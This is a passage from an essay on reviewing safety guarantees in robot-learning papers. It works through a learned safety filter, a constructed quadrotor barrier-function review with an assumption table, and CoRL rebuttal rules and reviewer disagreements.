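The density is smooth in the next state $y$, as the paper states. But if $F$ jumps at some $x$, the density jumps there too. With noise of 0.1 m/s, the density of "moving up at 0.5 m/s" is about 4 per m/s for the ball that has landed and practically zero for the one that hasn't. The compactness proof relies on continuity in $x$, because it needs two nearby current states to have nearly the same density.

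Noise that acts before the contact can help. If the robot's torque is random, both balls have some chance of landing in time, and that chance changes gradually with starting height. The appendix's example is Gaussian sensor noise, but sensor noise disturbs the robot's measurements and affects the ball only through later commands.

The theory can be partly repaired. When noise is added after the jump, the expected value of any bounded function at the next step is a smooth function of $F(x)$, which is enough to prove that the operator is compact (the property that makes it resemble a matrix). Jang and colleagues do not give this argument, but it would replace their proof of that step. However, it no longer follows that $\varphi$ is continuous. It may jump wherever contact begins, and the neural network that approximates it is continuous, so the learned safety score may be least accurate around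 contact, where many robots fail.

The assumption about reaching every state has a related problem. The hopping robot's set includes states in which the torso is just above the limit and falling fast. Without an extremely unlikely disturbance, the robot fails at the next step and never reaches the rest of the set. Gaussian noise on every state variable would formally satisfy the assumption by giving such a disturbance a tiny probability. If the assumption fails, $\varphi$ may be zero in states from which failure is certain, which is a sensible score for them.

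The appendix omits a more important assumption, that the learned network is accurate. The theorems describe the exact $\gamma$ and $\varphi$, but the robot uses a network trained to approximate them. Other eigenfunctions also satisfy the equation, so the training loss has no unique minimum, and the evidence that training finds the right eigenfunction is empirical. The paper gives no bound on the network's error. Its limitations section does warn that the method may overestimate safety early in training and may fail to recognise unfamiliar states.

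In the experiment with a real arm, the arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. At every step, a policy trained on demonstrations proposed 50 actions, and the network scored them. Choosing the action with the tenth-highest score worked best. Jang and colleagues attribute the weaker results from choosing the highest-scoring action to actions unlike those in the training data.

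The researchers ran 20 trials for each setting and found that filtering improved both safety and task success. They claim no guarantee for the arm, so the gaps in the appendix do not undermine this result. A reviewer could ask for the counts of safe and successful trials, with uncertainty intervals, and for a fresh set of trials with the chosen setting. When researchers pick the best of several settings and report the same trials they used to pick it, luck tends to make that setting look better than it is.

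### A constructed review

Suppose a paper presents a filter for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The paper is invented but combines features of many real ones. According to its abstract, the method "guarantees collision-free flight in cluttered spaces".

The authors fitted a Gaussian process to flight data to predict the drone's acceleration. They assume the prediction error never exceeds 0.5 m/s², which is two of the model's standard deviations. According to the model, the drone can brake at 4 m/s², so the filter plans with 3.5 m/s². The theorem states that the drone never comes within 30 cm of an obstacle. It never did in 1,000 simulated runs on the nominal model, which is the Gaussian process with no error added. The authors also report no collisions in ten one-minute flights in one room, at up to 2 m/s.

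The reviewer's inventory might look like this:

| Assumption | Where it enters the proof | Status | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration error is at most 0.5 m/s² | Stopping distance | Plausible, since nothing in the paper justifies two standard deviations | An error of 1 m/s² adds about 10 cm to the stopping distance at 2 m/s |
| The drone brakes as soon as the filter commands it | Stopping distance | Known to be false, because the drone has to tilt first | A delay of 0.15 s adds 30 cm |
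| The filter acts continuously | Invariance theorem | Known to be false, because it runs 50 times a second | The drone travels up to 4 cm between checks |
| An allowed command exists at every state in the set | Validity of the barrier function | Proved for one obstacle only | The theorem specifies no command |
| The filter knows the drone's position and every obstacle | Value of the barrier function | Measured for position, with a motion-capture system; the obstacle map was drawn by hand | An obstacle missing from the map offers no protection at all |

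The first three errors could add up to about 44 cm, more than the 30 cm guaranteed in the paper. The reviewer has therefore found a specific way the drone could hit a wall, even if the proof is correct for the model.

The simulations cannot reveal this because they use the same model as the theorem, without the tilt delay. They do show that the program is consistent with the theorem in the cases tried. Ten flights without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, even if the authors drew the conditions at random. The reviewer also does not know whether the filter intervened during those flights. When reviewers asked another group of researchers how often the verified shield around their neural policy intervened, the researchers replied that after training it typically did not, and that on three of their benchmarks it never did (NeurIPS, 2020). The shield may still have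 been useful during training, but successful runs in which a filter never intervenes are evidence about the policy, not about whether the filter can prevent a failure.

The reviewer could then write these requests:

1. Replace "guarantees collision-free flight" in the abstract with a statement that includes the theorem's main conditions.
2. Explain where the 0.5 m/s² comes from. If two standard deviations is a convention, call the bound an assumption.
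3. Add the tilt delay and the time between checks to the stopping distance, or show that the margin covers them.
4. Prove that an allowed command exists between two obstacles, or limit the theorem to obstacles far enough apart for the one-obstacle proof to apply.
5. Describe the 1,000 simulated runs as a test of the program.
6. From the logs of the ten flights, report how often the filter changed a command, how often it found no solution, the smallest distance to an obstacle, and the largest model error.
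7. State how many flights took place in total, how the authors chose these ten, and whether a pilot intervened in any.

None of these requires another flight. The sixth could matter most, because ten minutes at 50 cycles a second provides 30,000 filter decisions. If the largest model error was 0.8 m/s², the assumed bound is false and the authors need a larger margin. If it was 0.3 m/s², the bound held in these ten flights, but ten flights are only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 74% of similar flights would stay within 0.3 m/s².

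If the authors want to keep a claim about the physical drone, they need flights that force the filter to act. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen et al., 2024) reports such tests of a safety filter on two kinds of four-legged robot, under large disturbances that included tugging the robots and having them walk on terrain that the model did not include. For the quadrotor, a pilot could fly at a foam wall from several distances and at several speeds to test whether the filter stops the drone.

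Suppose the authors answer the requests but fly no more. The following claim survives:

> For a drone model with acceleration error of at most 0.5 m/s² and a stated tilt delay, the filter keeps the drone at least 30 cm from fixed, mapped obstacles with sufficient space between them. With its original, shorter stopping distance, the program kept the same clearance in 1,000 simulated runs without model error or the tilt delay. The drone had no collisions in ten one-minute flights with that program, in one room and at up to 2 m/s.

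This wording leaves out "guarantees" and "cluttered spaces", and describes the flights in a separate sentence from the theorem. Its first sentence is accurate only if the authors have corrected the stopping distance as requested. If they cannot, the theorem covers only a drone that brakes instantly, and the abstract has to state that limit.

### What CoRL lets reviewers demand

A review is useful only if the authors can act on it under the venue's rules. For 2026, CoRL requires every paper to include a limitations section that describes limiting assumptions and failure modes. The section counts towards the eight-page limit, so authors have to cut other material to fit it. CoRL asks reviewers to check that the section is honest, and tells them that a frank one is "a sign of a careful paper, not a weakness". NeurIPS (2026) likewise advises reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets to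 reward authors for being open about limitations.

These rules protect authors who admit that an assumption is false. Without them, authors would be safest staying silent and hoping that no reviewer notices. But a limitation on page eight does not correct an overstated abstract, so the reviewer can praise the admission and still ask the authors to put it in the abstract.

Authors reply to the reviews in a one-page rebuttal, but the 2026 instructions for reviewers are not quite consistent about what it should cover. One paragraph says that it should address the core concerns of the reviewers and the area chair, who oversees a group of papers. Another restricts it to factual errors, as do the instructions for authors, and tells reviewers not to request additional experimental results. CoRL had already told reviewers in 2025 not to ask for new results. Its *instruction for rebuttal* (2025) told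 authors that they could ignore any such request and that area chairs would not count the omission against them.

The rule makes sense because authors have only a week to reply to their reviews (4 to 11 August in 2026), which is hardly enough time to repair a drone and fly it 59 times. It is unclear whether the rule also excludes numbers from existing logs. The 2025 text allows "additional details specifically requested by the reviewers", which seems to include a count of filter interventions during flights the authors have already described. It probably doesn't include new simulations, even if they would take little time to run.

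Starting in 2026, CoRL can reject a paper before rebuttal if no reviewer rates it at least a weak accept. Senior area chairs and the program chairs look at all such cases before deciding. CoRL asks reviewers, before they score a paper below weak accept, to consider whether the authors could reasonably resolve the problem in a rebuttal. It also asks them to write a review that stands on its own, in case the authors never get to respond.

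For the quadrotor paper, this means separating problems of wording from problems with the result. The authors can promise a narrower abstract in one sentence. Under the instructions for authors, they cannot upload a revised paper during the rebuttal, but accepted papers get a ninth page to respond to reviewers' feedback. So an overclaim alone is a poor reason for a score that could end the process early, unless the paper has little to offer without it. A missing proof that an allowed command exists is harder to supply on one page. If the theorem is the main contribution, this gap can justify a low score.

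Under these rules, a reviewer who believes the paper needs more flights has to decide at the start whether it deserves acceptance without them, because the reviewer can't ask for the flights and wait for the results. It helps if the review gives a verdict on each claim, for example: "I would accept the claim about the model, but the present evidence does not support the claim about the drone."

### Where reviewers still disagree

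Some public reviews show disagreement even where the wording is clear. These reviews are of accepted papers, and CoRL keeps reviews of rejected papers private, so the public record probably underrepresents cases in which reviewers found an assumption fatal.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) presented a method that learns a Gaussian process model of a system and uses a Lyapunov function to decide where it can safely explore. The three reviewers whose reports NeurIPS (2017) published reached different conclusions about similar weaknesses. One reviewer found the assumptions somewhat restrictive for real problems but "acceptable in the case of a more theoretical paper". The reviewer also doubted that the algorithm would be very useful exactly as presented, and asked how dividing the state space into a grid affected the guarantees.

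Another reviewer favored rejecting the paper, mainly because of how it treated earlier work. This reviewer also questioned whether such guarantees were useful and found the experiment too simple. The third recommended acceptance, although the paper tested the method in only one setting. After reading the authors' reply, the third reviewer lowered the recommendation to a plain accept, because it was hard to see that the paper had described an important theorem correctly.

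The reviewers disagreed partly about what a theorem is for. A theorem meant to certify a robot fails if the robot does not meet one of its assumptions, but when a theorem is meant to explain why a method should work, or to give others something to improve, an unmet assumption is a reason for further research. The adaptive control proofs of the 1970s failed as certificates, but researchers later built better theorems on them. A reviewer can respect both purposes by rejecting any claim that depends on an unmet assumption, then asking whether the rest of the paper is worth publishing. People will still disagree about the second question, because a theorem whose conditions no known robot can meet may be a useful first step or a dead end, and it can take decades to find out which.

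A related dispute is whether a theory paper must include an experiment on a robot. CoRL has not always required one. In 2021 it accepted *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, which learns controllers with safety and stability guarantees for uncertain models and tests them in simulation. By the standard in the table, this is enough for a claim about models. A claim about a particular robot would need measurements from that robot, but not necessarily a complete demonstration. For example, bench tests of a motor's delay may support an assumption better than a video of a successful flight.

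A reviewer should ask for a hardware experiment only to test a named assumption. The best argument for requiring hardware experiments is that theorists who never work with robots may keep choosing convenient assumptions. A model might omit a delay, for example, and nobody may notice until a machine crashes. But a compulsory experiment can easily become a formality. Ten easy flights added to satisfy a reviewer would take weeks and still not reveal the missing delay.

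Many laboratories cannot afford a humanoid or a motion-capture room, and a strict hardware rule would shut them out of some topics, however good their mathematics is. CoRL's limits on rebuttals protect them from last-minute demands for experiments, but its preference for real hardware still puts them at a disadvantage in the first round of scores. Published flight logs and borrowed equipment can reduce the cost. Data from these sources support claims about the machines that produced them, which may be enough for a paper that does not depend on a particular robot.

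If the authors do not run the checks, someone else has to run them later. A company that wants to fly the quadrotor near people would have to measure the tilt delay and the model error, and handle hazards the theorem does not cover. In a published meta-review of a paper on reinforcement learning with safety guarantees, NeurIPS (2020) suggested telling casual readers that such a guarantee does not replace the safety requirements of a particular field. The example was a diabetes treatment, which would still need medical oversight. A paper with a narrow claim and a full list of assumptions leaves the company with as much work as a vague one, but the company can use the list to decide what to measure.
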